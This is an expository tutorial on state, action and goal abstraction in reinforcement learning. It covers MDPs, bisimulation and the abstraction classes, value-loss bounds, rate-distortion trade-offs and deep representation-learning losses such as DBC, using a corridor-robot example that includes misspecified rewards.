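# State and goal abstraction in reinforcement learning: specifying objectives, transferring them, and getting them wrong

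## What is an abstraction, and where does the agent's objective enter?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents that learn by acting. The agent, a program or a robot controlled by one, observes its situation, picks an action, receives a number called a reward, and enters a new situation. Over many rounds, it adjusts its choices to increase its total reward, without being told which action was right. A designer who wants the agent to achieve something must express that objective in the reward, or in something that serves the same purpose, such as a goal the agent receives as input.

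An abstraction describes a problem more coarsely by treating some different situations as the same. *The Value of Abstraction* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a hiker who wants to get back to a camp on the far side of a river. "West of the river" covers many exact positions, but it is nearly all the hiker needs to know to plan the way home. A hiker who has dropped a watch on the west bank needs much more detail. Which differences an agent can ignore depends on what it is meant to achieve, so the theory of abstraction and the problem of stating objectives often overlap.

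### Markov decision processes

The usual mathematical model of how an agent interacts with its world is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function R(s, a, s′) giving the number the agent receives on that step, and a discount factor γ, at most 1, that multiplies a reward once for each step before it arrives. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action.

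A policy π is a rule for acting. For every state it gives an action, or a probability for each action. The value of a policy from a state is the expected discounted sum of rewards from there on, and it obeys a recursive equation:

V_π(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V_π(s′) ]

The value of a state is the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the actions the agent might take and the states they might lead to. An optimal policy has the highest achievable value in every state.

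Two of these parts, the reward function and the discount factor, describe the agent's objective, while the transition function describes how the environment works (Konidaris, 2019, *On the necessity of abstraction*). Richard Sutton and Michael Littman, two reinforcement learning researchers, formulated the reward hypothesis, the claim that a reward can express everything people mean by a goal. Abel (2020) assumes this hypothesis in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* and remarks that it deserves a proper philosophical treatment.

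A small example, adapted from a hallway in Abel's thesis, makes all this concrete. A robot is in a corridor 3 columns wide and 10 rows long, which makes 30 states. It starts in row 1, in a random column, and can move forward, back, left or right; a move into a wall leaves it where it was. On reaching row 10 it earns 10 and the run ends. Steps cost nothing and there is no discount, so γ = 1. (Abel's definition of an MDP requires γ below 1, to keep endless sums finite. Konidaris's allows 1, which is harmless here because the robot can collect the reward only once.)

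The best value from any starting cell is 10, and going straight forward achieves it in nine moves. A route that zigzags or wanders first can also earn 10, because without a discount extra moves don't reduce the return. With γ = 0.9, the direct route would be worth 10 × 0.9⁸, about 4.3, and any detour would lower that value.

### Merging states

A state abstraction is a function φ that maps each detailed state, called a ground state, to an abstract state. In the corridor, if φ keeps the row and drops the column, the 30 ground states become 10 abstract ones.

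An agent that uses φ chooses its action from the row alone. Its policy π_φ still works in the real corridor, since the robot can look up its cell, compute the row and take the action π_φ assigns to it. The natural measure of harm is the value loss, which is how much value the agent gives up by following the best policy found in the abstract problem instead of the best policy in the ground problem. Here the abstract policy "go forward in every row" earns 10 from every start, the most any policy can earn, so the loss is zero. Some kinds of abstraction guarantee zero loss in any MDP.

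To plan with rows, the agent also needs transition probabilities and rewards between rows, and φ by itself does not supply them. The usual construction adds a weighting w, which assigns each ground state a share of its abstract state, with the shares inside each abstract state summing to 1. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, write the resulting abstract MDP as a pair of weighted averages, where x and x′ are abstract states:

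T_φ(x′ | x, a) = Σ_{s in x} w(s) Σ_{s′ in x′} T(s′ | s, a)

R_φ(x, a) = Σ_{s in x} w(s) R(s, a)

In the empty corridor, the choice of w makes no difference. "Forward" leads from each of the three cells in row 4 to row 5 with probability 1, so any weighted average is also 1. But one abstraction generally allows many abstract MDPs, one for each weighting, and they can differ greatly.

The disagreement appears if a pillar stands in the middle cell of row 5. From row 4, "forward" then succeeds in the outer columns and fails in the middle one, so equal weights give a success probability of two thirds. The weights could instead come from experience, with the robot always going forward, making one run from each column, and giving up after 100 moves. Each outer run contributes one successful attempt at leaving row 4, and the middle run contributes 97 failures. These counts give a success probability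 of 2 in 99, about 2 per cent, although the corridor and φ have not changed.

*Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) weights states by how often a policy visits them. This permits much smaller abstract problems but has two drawbacks, both visible in the pillar example. The abstraction becomes tied to a particular policy, and the abstract process can be random even when the original is deterministic, as the corridor is.

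### Loss of the Markov property

Neither two thirds nor 2 per cent is the right probability on any particular occasion. The robot will get through if it is in an outer column and won't if it is in the middle one. The next row therefore depends on the robot's column, which the abstract state doesn't record. History can partly restore this information. If the robot has just tried to go forward from row 4 and failed, it must be in the middle column, so its chance on the next attempt is zero. Because history helps predict the next row even when the current row is known, the process over rows is not Markov.

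The error affects planning. In the abstract MDP with equal weights, "always forward" has a value of 10, because a robot with a two-thirds chance of getting through on each attempt eventually succeeds. In the real corridor, the same policy earns 10 from two of the three starting columns and nothing from the third, an average of about 6.7. A planner that relies on the abstract model would treat this policy as optimal and would not search for a better one.

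Vereecken and colleagues give a starker, deterministic example with five states. From state 1, action *a* leads to state 2a and action *b* leads to state 2b, and the abstraction merges 2a with 2b. Taking *a* from the merged state then always leads to state 3 if the previous action was *a*, and never if it was *b*. The expected reward is also 0 or 1 depending on the previous action. No single transition probability or reward for the merged state is therefore correct for both histories.

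For the process over abstract states to stay Markov whatever the agent does, merged states must generally have the same rewards and the same probability of reaching each abstract state next. Most groupings do not meet this condition. The weighted-average construction hides the problem because it yields an MDP by definition. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that this common formulation assumes abstract transitions and rewards that do not vary with the policy or the time step. The paper gives conditions under which an abstraction keeps the Markov property and a method for training such an abstraction from the agent's experience.

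An older remedy is to add memory to the state. Abel notes that including the last few steps usually makes a process Markov again. In the pillar corridor, one extra bit recording whether the last move failed is enough for the robot to succeed, because it can then step left after a bump in row 4 and carry on.

However, a non-Markov abstraction need not lose any value. Abel's illustration merges the cells of a single row of the hallway and leaves the rest of the grid unchanged. The agent may leave the merged row in any column, depending on where it entered, and no Markov model over the abstract states can track that. Yet the column doesn't matter for reaching the exit, so a planner can still find a good policy with the wrong model. Merging the cells of every other row in the same way also fixes the model, because it no longer has to predict the column.

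### Goals and actions

An agent can describe goals coarsely as well as states. A goal abstraction maps states to goals, and all states mapped to the same goal count as the same success. For example, the goal "be in row 10" is met in any of three cells. The goal abstraction is independent of the state abstraction. A robot may steer using all 30 cells, as it would need to do to get around the pillar, even though its goal specifies only the row.

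Actions can be coarse too. The standard way to represent a coarse action is as an option, a multi-step action with three components: the set of states where the agent may start it, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule for when it stops. "Go forward until row 5" is an option, and so is crossing the bridge in Ho and colleagues' hiker example.

### Why agents need abstractions, and what makes one good

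The case for abstraction begins with the resources an agent needs: experience to learn about its environment, and memory and computation to work out what to do. Ho and colleagues observe that both requirements grow exponentially as problems grow. Konidaris argues that this creates a dilemma for any agent meant to do many different things. Without rich senses and fine control of its body, there will be tasks it cannot perform at all, but with all that detail in the state, many tasks become too large to solve.

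Konidaris uses chess as an example. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned the game by playing itself for about four hours, received the board as an 8-by-8 array in which each square was empty or held one of six types of piece in one of two colours. Its available actions were the legal moves. Human designers had provided both the array and the set of actions. A robot at a real table gets camera images and can move its joints, and the same position looks different on another board or from another angle. Konidaris concludes that the robot could feasibly learn chess only by building something like AlphaZero's array for itself, and that it would need a different description for scheduling a flight. He models the robot's whole life as one large MDP whose reward changes with the task, so the small description has to fit the current task.

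Deep neural networks have learned to play Atari video games from raw pixels, without anyone supplying an array. Konidaris conjectures that their success still probably comes in part from an abstraction they build internally, because a layered network passes its input through a series of transformations and chooses actions using only the output of the last one. If he is right, such an agent still merges situations, but nobody has a list of which ones.

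Abel proposes three tests for an abstraction. It should be cheap to find, it should make learning and planning faster, and it should still permit near-optimal behaviour. He measures the last of these by the value loss in the worst starting state. Each test is easy to pass alone, and so is any pair:

- Leaving the states and actions as they are costs nothing to construct and loses no value, but it speeds nothing up.
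- Collapsing everything into one state and one action is free and makes planning trivial, but the behaviour is usually bad. (The empty corridor is a lucky exception if the one action happens to be "forward".)
- Grouping states by their optimal action gives a small problem that can still represent optimal behaviour, but the designer must first solve the original problem to know the groups.

Meeting all three together is difficult. Each can be met to a greater or lesser degree, so Abel treats the choice of abstraction as a trade-off that depends on the agent's purposes and resources.

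### Intended, specified and learned objectives

The agent's objective enters Abel's scheme in the third test, as a reward function that somebody has already written. Zero value loss means that the agent loses no value, as measured by that reward, by using the abstraction. It does not mean that the reward is the right one, so it helps to distinguish three terms. The intended objective is what the designer wants done. The specified objective is the reward or formula the designer gives the agent. The learned goal is the objective that best describes what the trained agent pursues.

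An abstraction can make any two of these differ. Suppose the corridor without the pillar has a vase in one of its cells, and the designer wants the vase to stay whole. If the reward depends only on rows, the agent earns the same 10 whether it smashes the vase or passes beside it. The specified objective then differs from the intended one, and an agent that learns the reward perfectly will have a learned goal its designer did not want.

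Now suppose the designer corrects the reward by adding a penalty for breakage, but the robot's sensor reports only the row. The specified objective matches the intention again, but the robot cannot tell a cell with a vase from the cell next to it, so it will appear to pursue only row 10. From its behaviour in this corridor, an observer could not tell whether the robot lacks information about the vase or has learned to disregard it.

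The abstraction may also form during training, inside a network that receives every detail. Suppose the vase is gone, the robot has a camera, and a lamp stands in row 10 in every training run. Being in row 10 then always coincides with being beside the lamp, and the network may come to treat the two as the same. The robot earns 10 every time, and its value loss in the training corridor is zero. If someone later moves the lamp to row 6, the robot may well go to row 6 and stay there.

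## Which state abstractions keep the best behaviour for a given reward?

Merging the cells of each row did not harm the corridor robot's plans until a pillar stood in the way. In 2006, Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman looked for the general rule behind such cases. They gathered the conditions that earlier researchers had placed on merging states, defined five classes of abstraction from them, and proved which classes let an agent plan in the smaller problem and still act optimally in the original one.

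The conditions use four quantities. Q_π(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following policy π afterwards. Q*(s, a) is the value of taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards, and V*(s) is the largest Q*(s, a) over all actions. R(s, a) is the expected reward of taking a in s.

### Five conditions for merging

Abel restates the five as follows, where s₁ and s₂ are any two ground states that φ maps to the same abstract state.

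1. Same model: for every action a and every abstract state C, R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a) and Σ_{s′ in C} T(s′ | s₁, a) = Σ_{s′ in C} T(s′ | s₂, a). Merged states pay the same and lead to each abstract state with the same probability. Researchers call such a relation between states a bisimulation.
2. Same Q-values under every policy: Q_π(s₁, a) = Q_π(s₂, a) for every action a and every policy π. The rewards may arrive at different times, but each action is worth the same in both states whatever the agent does later.
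3. Same optimal Q-values: Q*(s₁, a) = Q*(s₂, a) for every action a. Each action is worth the same in both states as long as the agent acts optimally afterwards.
4. Same optimal action and value: the same action is best in both states, and V*(s₁) = V*(s₂). Inferior actions may be worth different amounts.
5. Same optimal action: π*(s₁) = π*(s₂). The states need to agree on what to do, but not on what it is worth.

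An abstraction that meets one of these conditions also meets every condition below it, so the list is ordered from the finest class to the coarsest.

Two states, u and w, show how each successive abstraction in the list allows more states to be merged. The discount is 0.9 and the agent has two actions, a and b. In u, action a gives a reward of 9 and ends the run. In w, action a gives no reward and leads to a third state, v, where either action gives a reward of 10 and ends the run. In both u and w, action b gives no reward and ends the run. The models of u and w differ because the reward for action a comes one step later from w. But that later reward is discounted to 0.9 × 10 = 9, so action a is worth 9 in both u and w under every policy.

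If b now gives no reward in v, a is worth nothing in w under a policy that picks b in v, but it is still worth 9 in u. So u and w agree only in their optimal Q-values. If b also gives a reward of 5 in u, the optimal Q-values differ too, though a is still the best action and still worth 9 in both states. If the reward for a in u then drops to 8, the two states share only their best action.

The ordering holds if "every policy" means every policy that acts the same way in states that are merged together. An agent that sees only the abstract state cannot follow any other kind. The ordering can fail if policies may treat merged states differently. In the empty corridor, for example, merging by row satisfies the same-model condition, but a policy could go forward everywhere in the left column and back everywhere in the middle one. With a discount of 0.9, moving forward from row 8 is then worth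 9 in the left column and 0 in the middle one.

Walsh, Li and Littman's *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* describes a grid world in which the classes of abstraction produce state spaces of very different sizes. Each state consists of two coordinates, X and Y, plus a colour and a counter with d possible values each. The agent can advance the counter for a reward of −1, or advance the colour for a reward of −1 minus the current colour number. Neither action helps it navigate the grid. The counter affects no action's value, so an abstraction that preserves optimal Q-values can drop it, but must keep the colour because the reward for advancing the colour depends on it. An abstraction that preserves only the best action and its value can drop the colour as well. One that preserves only the best action can also drop Y, leaving just X. The number of states is proportional to d² in the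 full problem and to d in the abstraction that keeps the colour, and doesn't depend on d in the other two.

### Why four of the five lose no value

Under the first four conditions, the best policy in the abstract MDP is also optimal in the ground MDP, whatever weighting w the designer uses to average the merged states. The reason is easiest to see for equal optimal Q-values. Give each abstract state C the Q-values that its members share, and V*(C) for the largest of them. The value of action a in the abstract problem is then

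R_φ(C, a) + γ Σ_C′ T_φ(C′ | C, a) V*(C′) = Σ_{s in C} w(s) [ R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ]

The bracket on the right is Q*(s, a), which is the same for every s in C, so averaging leaves it unchanged. The true values therefore solve the abstract problem, and they are the only solution when γ is below 1.

When merged states share only the best action and its value, the averaged values of the inferior actions may be wrong for a particular state. But each inferior action's value is below V* in every merged state, so its average is too, and the best action still has the highest value.

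This is also why a non-Markov abstraction can be harmless, as it was when Abel merged a single row of the hallway. Of the five conditions, only the same-model condition ensures that the abstract process stays Markov. In the first version of the example, an agent that merges u and w cannot predict whether a will end the run or lead to v, but planning still works because a is worth 9 either way.

Learning from experience demands a little more of an abstraction than planning does. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate of each Q-value and after every step moves it towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Walsh and colleagues report that Q-learning on abstract states converges to an optimal policy whenever merged states share their optimal Q-values. If merged states share only the best action and its value, the estimates settle when the agent's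 behaviour stays fixed but may never settle while it keeps changing. In both cases, the action with the highest estimate is optimal.

### When the same best action is not enough

Merging states that share only an optimal action carries no such guarantee, as an example with three states shows. Action a ends the run in both s1 and s2, with a reward of 10 in s1 and 1 in s2. Every other action in these two states gives no reward, so a is best in both and the coarsest condition allows an agent to merge them. In s0, action y gives a reward of 3 and ends the run, while action x gives no reward and leads to s2.

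With equal weights, a gives a reward of 5.5 in the merged state, the average of 10 and 1. With a discount of 0.9, x is worth 0.9 × 5.5 = 4.95 in the abstract problem, more than the 3 from y, so the planner picks x. But x leads to s2, where the agent receives only 1, so the true value of x is 0.9, which is 2.1 less than that of y. The planner makes the same mistake whenever s1 has more than about 26 per cent of the weight in the merged state.

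The agent could have behaved optimally with these abstract states, because the policy "y in s0, a in the merged state" depends only on them and is optimal from all three states. Planning did not find this policy because it evaluated x using the average value of two states with very different values.

This probably explains an apparent contradiction in Abel's thesis. In a table, he gives a value loss of zero for abstractions that preserve only the optimal action. He then restates a theorem by Li, Walsh and Littman (Theorem 2.2 in the thesis) that such abstractions do not always preserve the optimal policy. The best policy that the abstract states can express does have zero loss, because merged states share an optimal action and an abstract policy can always choose it. But value loss measures the policy that planning in the abstract MDP returns, and its loss can be 2.1, or more with larger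 rewards.

The coarsest class still appeals, partly because an agent can look for it in policies it has already learned. Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, treat state variables as irrelevant when they make no difference to optimal behaviour, and give statistical methods for detecting this. They also use multi-step actions to benefit from such abstractions safely. Walsh and colleagues suggest policy search instead, which can compare whole policies by their return in the ground problem. In the three-state example, trying each policy from s0 would give 3 for y and 0.9 for x, without using the misleading average.

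### Merging states that are only similar

In many problems no two states are exactly alike. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, therefore allow an agent to merge states whose optimal Q-values differ by at most ε for every action:

|Q*(s₁, a) − Q*(s₂, a)| ≤ ε

With rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the value loss from any state is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². Abel's thesis gives the bound as 2εRMax/(1 − γ)², where RMax is the largest reward. The two bounds are equal when RMax is 1.

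The proof has three steps. First, averaging over merged states can put a Q-value off by up to ε, and errors from later steps add to this, discounted by γ per step, so the total error is at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, or ε/(1 − γ). Second, the planner may overestimate its chosen action by that amount and underestimate the best action by the same amount, so one choice loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). Third, the agent may make such a choice at every step, so the total discounted loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)².

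These divisions make the bound weak. With RMax = 1 and γ = 0.9, no policy can earn more than 10. If ε is 0.1, the bound is 20, which exceeds that maximum and so guarantees nothing. If ε is 0.01, the bound is 2, a fifth of the maximum. In general, the bound is informative only when ε is below (1 − γ)/2. At γ = 0.99, ε must be below 0.005, even though Q-values can be as high as 100. An abstraction can still be good when its bound is uninformative, because the bound covers the worst MDP and the worst weighting, and the actual loss may be much smaller.

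An agent could instead merge states with similar rewards and transition probabilities, which it can compare without first solving the problem. But Abel and colleagues obtain a much worse bound for this method. The factor 1/(1 − γ)² becomes (1 + γ(|S| − 1))/(1 − γ)³, where |S| is the number of ground states. For 30 states and γ = 0.9, the factor rises from 100 to 27,100. Requiring equal models is the strictest of the five conditions, but nearly equal models give a weaker guarantee than nearly equal optimal values because small errors in many transition probabilities can add up.

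### The smallest abstraction

Similarity also makes it harder to choose the groups. If s₁ is within ε of s₂, and s₂ is within ε of s₃, then s₁ and s₃ may be up to 2ε apart. There may then be many ways to divide the states, and finding the one with the fewest groups is NP-hard. This means that no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the number of states, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

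Finding the smallest abstraction is NP-hard even with only two actions. Each state corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its two optimal Q-values, and the agent may merge a set of states if their points fit inside an axis-aligned square with sides of length ε. The task is then to cover all the points with as few of these squares as possible, which is a known NP-hard problem. Any arrangement of points can occur, because a designer can make each action give the required reward and end the episode.

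Abel's thesis includes a method that avoids the search. It divides the range of Q-values into intervals of width d and merges two states if, for every action, their Q-values fall in the same interval. The loss is at most 2dRMax/(1 − γ)². Nearly identical states on either side of a boundary stay separate, so the method may produce more groups than necessary.

Exact bisimulation also avoids the problem. The algorithm starts with all states in one group, then splits any group whose members differ in their rewards or in their probability of reaching some group, and repeats this until no more splits are needed. This produces the coarsest abstraction that satisfies the same-model condition, in time polynomial in the number of states. But as Abel and colleagues point out, when a robot moves objects around, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of objects.

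### Distances between states

Exact bisimulation gives a yes-or-no answer, and a tiny change in one reward can turn a yes into a no. A bisimulation metric replaces the answer with a distance. Norm Ferns, Prakash Panangaden and Doina Precup introduced such metrics for MDPs in 2004. In a common form, the distance between states s and t is

d(s, t) = max_a [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ W_d( T(· | s, a), T(· | t, a) ) ]

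W_d is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions over next states. It is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, where the distance from s′ to t′ is d(s′, t′). Although d appears on both sides of the definition, there is a single solution when γ is below 1. A program can find it by starting with all distances at zero and applying the formula repeatedly until they stop changing.

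States at distance zero are bisimilar, and the optimal values of two states never differ by more than the distance between them. In the three-state example, s1 and s2 are 9 apart, which is a clear reason not to merge them. The metric can also give a large distance between states that could safely be merged. In the first version of u and w, the immediate rewards for action a differ by 9, and state v is 10 away from the end of the run. The distance between u and w is therefore 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18, even though every action has the same value in both.

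Computing these distances exactly requires the full model, so several methods train neural networks to approximate them. *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2026) bounds the error of an approximate abstraction in terms of its mismatches in reward and transition probability. It also shows that the error stays bounded when the abstracted process is one component of a larger system, provided that the system uses the component only once and every feedback loop satisfies a contraction condition, which discounting can ensure.

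### Matching actions as well as states

The corridor with the pillar has a left-right symmetry that cannot be used by merging only states with equal models or equal Q-values. With γ = 0.9, moving left in the left outer cell of row 4 wastes a move by bumping into the wall and is worth about 5.3. Moving left in the right outer cell takes the robot behind the pillar and is worth about 4.8. The Q-values differ, so the cells stay separate, even though moving left in one cell is equivalent to moving right in the other.

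An MDP homomorphism captures this by mapping actions as well as states. A function f_S(s) gives the abstract state and a function f_A(s, a) gives the abstract action, so the same ground action can have different abstract labels in different states. State-action pairs with the same abstract labels must have the same reward and the same probability of reaching each abstract state, as in bisimulation. In the corridor, a homomorphism could fold the grid along its centre line and replace "left" and "right" with "towards the wall" and "towards the middle" in the outer columns. The robot can plan in the folded corridor and translate each action back without losing any reward.

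Ravindran (2004), in *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, used this idea to build a framework for shrinking MDPs, drawing on the theory of finite-state automata. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, uses walking to show how common such relabelling is. "Advance the free leg" means a command to the right leg when the left is on the ground, and to the left leg on the next step.

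### Trading compression against value

Instead of fixing ε and looking for the fewest groups, a designer can put a price on detail. Rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with lossy compression, has two quantities for this. The rate is the number of bits that the compressed description retains about the original. The distortion is the average harm done by what it leaves out. For state abstraction, the trade-off is to minimise

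I(C; S) + β × (average distortion)

where I(C; S) is the mutual information between abstract and ground states. If all 30 cells of the corridor are equally likely, a full description carries 4.9 bits and the row alone carries 3.3. A small β favours compression and a large one favours accuracy. The abstraction can also be soft, which means that it assigns a ground state to several abstract states with different probabilities.

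The distortion measure determines what the compression preserves. Abel and others previously measured distortion against the behaviour of an expert demonstrator. Rosas uses a bisimulation-type distance and adds a separate penalty to the objective for information about actions.

He also addresses when an agent should change its level of detail. His main theorem bounds the error in the agent's value estimates:

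error ≤ (learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ)

The learning error measures how far the current estimates are from solving the abstract problem, and the abstraction error measures how much the merged states differ. Training reduces only the learning error. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the abstraction error is 0.05. With a learning error of 1, the bound is 10.5, and perfect learning would lower it to 0.5. Once the learning error is also 0.05, the bound is 1, and perfect learning would only halve it. Rosas's rule is to start with a coarse abstraction and refine it when the two errors are about equal.

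He tried the rule on three small benchmarks. Four Rooms is a grid of rooms joined by doorways. In Taxi, a driver picks up and drops off a passenger. In DoorKey, the agent must fetch a key and open a door. The table gives the effective share of state-action pairs that each method kept. The adaptive figures come from the first checkpoint at which the policy was optimal.

| Task | Exact bisimulation | Exact homomorphism | Adaptive abstraction |
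|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 100% | 95% | 32% |
| Taxi | 100% | 33% | 16% |
| DoorKey | 100% | 20% | 13% |

Exact bisimulation removed nothing in any of the tasks. The adaptive abstractions could be smaller because they tolerated errors in value that did not change the best action. In Four Rooms most of the saving came from merging states, in Taxi from merging actions, and in DoorKey from both. Even with the rule, the coarsest abstractions in Taxi lost too much, and performance improved only at fairly high levels of detail. All of these problems are small enough to store in a table, and Rosas leaves the case where an agent must estimate both kinds of error from samples to future work.

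### Learning with an abstraction that is slightly wrong

An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities has to explore. Optimistic algorithms encourage it to try actions it has rarely taken by adding a bonus to their estimated value. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) analyses such an algorithm when it is given only abstract states. The analysis measures regret, the total value lost over K episodes of H steps each, compared with always following the optimal policy.

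The inaccuracy of the abstraction enters through a single number:

ε_rep = H η_R + ½ H² η_P

Here η_R is the largest difference in reward between merged states, and η_P is the largest sum of absolute differences between their probabilities of reaching each abstract state. For episodes of 20 steps with equal rewards and an η_P of only 0.01, ε_rep is 2, compared with a maximum of 20 that an agent can earn in an episode.

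The upper bound on regret has two parts. The first comes from learning. It depends on the number of abstract states instead of the much larger number of ground states, and it grows with the square root of the number of steps, so its average per episode falls to a tenth after 100 times as many episodes. The second part is proportional to ε_rep × K, so the agent may incur this regret in every episode for as long as it keeps the abstraction. Kandemir and Çelikok also prove that in the worst case no agent acting through the abstraction can avoid recurring regret of this kind. Coarse abstractions are therefore most useful early on, which supports Rosas's case for refining them later.

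An agent can refine its abstraction only if it notices that the abstraction is too coarse, and some learning methods make this impossible. If the agent rates each candidate abstraction by how well it predicts its own next abstract state, an abstraction that merges everything into one state gets a perfect score. Kandemir and Çelikok show that an abstraction that merges states with different best actions can pass this test indefinitely, because the data the agent collects while using it never contradict it. Regret then grows in proportion to the number of episodes. They avoid this by comparing all the candidates by how well each predicts value. They prove that regret then grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, provided that some candidate is correct and the reward depends only on that candidate's abstract states.

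### Every guarantee depends on the reward

All of these results depend on the reward, either directly or through the Q-values. In another version of the corridor example, the vase is in the middle cell of row 6, there is no pillar, and γ = 0.9. As long as the reward doesn't depend on the vase, merging by row satisfies even the same-model condition, and the bisimulation distance between the vase's cell and the cells beside it is zero.

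Suppose the robot now loses 4 for entering the vase's cell. From the middle of row 5, going forward has value 6.56 − 4 = 2.56, while stepping aside first has value 5.90. From the outer cells of the row, going forward still has value 6.56. The best actions differ, so the three cells can't be merged even under the coarsest condition. Merging them was exact for the earlier reward but is unsafe for this one, which matters for any agent with more than one task.

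With a penalty of 0.5, going forward from the middle cell is worth 6.06, more than stepping aside, so the optimal policy goes through the vase. Because the penalty is too small, a robot that starts in the middle cell will break the vase even if it plans with all 30 cells, and a finer abstraction would not help.

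## Can neural networks learn to keep only what the reward depends on?

The methods so far compare states from a list, which has only 30 entries for the corridor. A robot with a camera has no such list. In the image experiments in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025), one observation is a stack of three colour images, each 84 pixels square. An observation therefore contains 63,504 numbers, and the agent will hardly ever see the same combination twice.

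Deep reinforcement learning uses an encoder, a neural network that turns each observation into a short vector called an embedding. Most of the agents Luo and colleagues tested use embeddings of 50 numbers. The parts of the agent that choose actions and estimate values receive only the embedding, so the encoder merges two observations when it gives them the same embedding. If two embeddings are close but not identical, the agent will usually act similarly and expect similar returns. An encoder is therefore a soft state abstraction, in which states can be more or less alike.

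Training, rather than a person, determines which details the embedding keeps. It adjusts the network to reduce a number called the loss, so the embedding tends to keep a detail if doing so lowers the loss.

### Four training signals

Suppose the corridor robot now has an overhead camera. The picture shows the robot, a vase in row 6 and a large television displaying random static. The reward is still 10 for reaching row 10, with no penalty for breaking the vase.

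**Rebuilding the observation.** A second network, the decoder, is trained to reconstruct the image from the embedding, and the loss is the difference in pixels. The embedding therefore keeps whatever fills much of the picture, such as the television, and may lose the position of the robot, which is small. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) describes this as a common failure when the relevant features occupy little of the image. In Luo and colleagues' image tasks, the irrelevant background takes up 92.6 to 99.7 per cent of the pixels. But the embedding will keep a vase that is large enough in the picture, whatever the reward is.

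**Predicting the next embedding.** A network predicts the next embedding from the current one and the action. Television static is unpredictable, so the encoder can lower the loss by dropping it. The robot's position is predictable and can stay, but so could a film on the television, since each frame resembles the last. The method's weakness is that a constant embedding is perfectly predictable, a flaw Kandemir and Çelikok also found in abstractions evaluated by self-prediction. Designers counter this by adding another signal, such as reward prediction, or by restricting how the target embedding can change during training.

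**Predicting reward or value.** Only a forward move from row 9 earns a reward, so a network that predicts just the next reward can merge rows 1 to 8. Predicting value separates them, because discounting gives each row a different value. Most deep agents already use errors in their value estimates to train the encoder. DeepMDP adds two more losses, one for predicting the reward and one for predicting the next embedding. Together these amount to a learned version of the same-model condition.

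One approach trains the network to make the distance between two states' embeddings match their estimated bisimulation distance, which measures how much the states differ in present and future reward. If the estimate is accurate, the embeddings keep the row and discard the column, the television and the vase.

Echchahed and Castro sort the field into six families. These include metric-based methods, such as bisimulation losses, and auxiliary tasks, which are extra predictions made alongside the main task. Reconstruction and reward prediction are auxiliary tasks. Non-contrastive methods give related observations similar embeddings, and contrastive methods also push the embeddings of unrelated observations apart. Predicting the next embedding counts as both an auxiliary task and a non-contrastive method. Attention-based methods learn which parts of the image to use.

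The remaining family, data augmentation, trains the agent on altered images, such as ones with shifted colours, so that it learns to ignore the alteration. Here the designer decides what is irrelevant, and can get it wrong. For example, training a self-driving car with strong colour shifts could teach it to ignore the difference between red and green lights.

### One bisimulation loss, step by step

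Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, introduced deep bisimulation for control, or DBC. They objected that a driving agent trained by reconstruction has to represent clouds and buildings as carefully as other cars. Their method works as follows:

1. The agent acts and stores each observation, action, reward and next observation in a memory.
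2. It draws a batch from the memory and pairs it with a shuffled copy, which gives random pairs of experiences i and j.
3. The encoder computes the embeddings z_i and z_j.
4. A learned model predicts a distribution over the next embedding for each experience, given the action the agent took.
5. The target distance is the difference between the two rewards plus the discounted distance between the two predicted distributions.
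6. Training adjusts the encoder to bring the actual distance between z_i and z_j closer to the target.

The loss for one pair is

J = ( ‖z_i − z_j‖₁ − |r_i − r_j| − γ W₂(P̂_i, P̂_j) )²

The first term adds up the absolute differences between the two embeddings. P̂_i and P̂_j are the predicted distributions, and W₂ is a version of the Wasserstein distance that has a simple formula for normal distributions.

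Suppose the rewards are 1 and 0.4, the predicted distributions are 2 apart and γ = 0.9. The target is 0.6 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.4. If the embeddings are only 1.5 apart, the loss is (1.5 − 2.4)² = 0.81 and the update pushes them apart. The algorithm holds the target fixed during the update, so the encoder cannot reduce the loss by changing the target.

Repeated updates spread reward information backwards. States with different immediate rewards separate first. The states leading to them then have different predicted successors, so their targets grow too.

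The bisimulation metric defined earlier takes the largest difference over all actions, but DBC compares only the actions the agent took. DBC also relies on a learned model and uses different distance measures in different parts of its loss. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021) point out in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* that these shortcuts violate the conditions of earlier proofs that a unique metric exists.

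Comparing only the chosen actions can even make the encoder sensitive to the background. Suppose two images differ only in their background, and two actions are equally good overall, but one gives its reward now and the other later. An optimal policy may choose one action for the first image and the other for the second. The rewards then differ, so the target can be above zero, and the encoder learns to separate the two images. Luo and colleagues use a case like this to show that the metric may fail to remove noise even when the policy is optimal.

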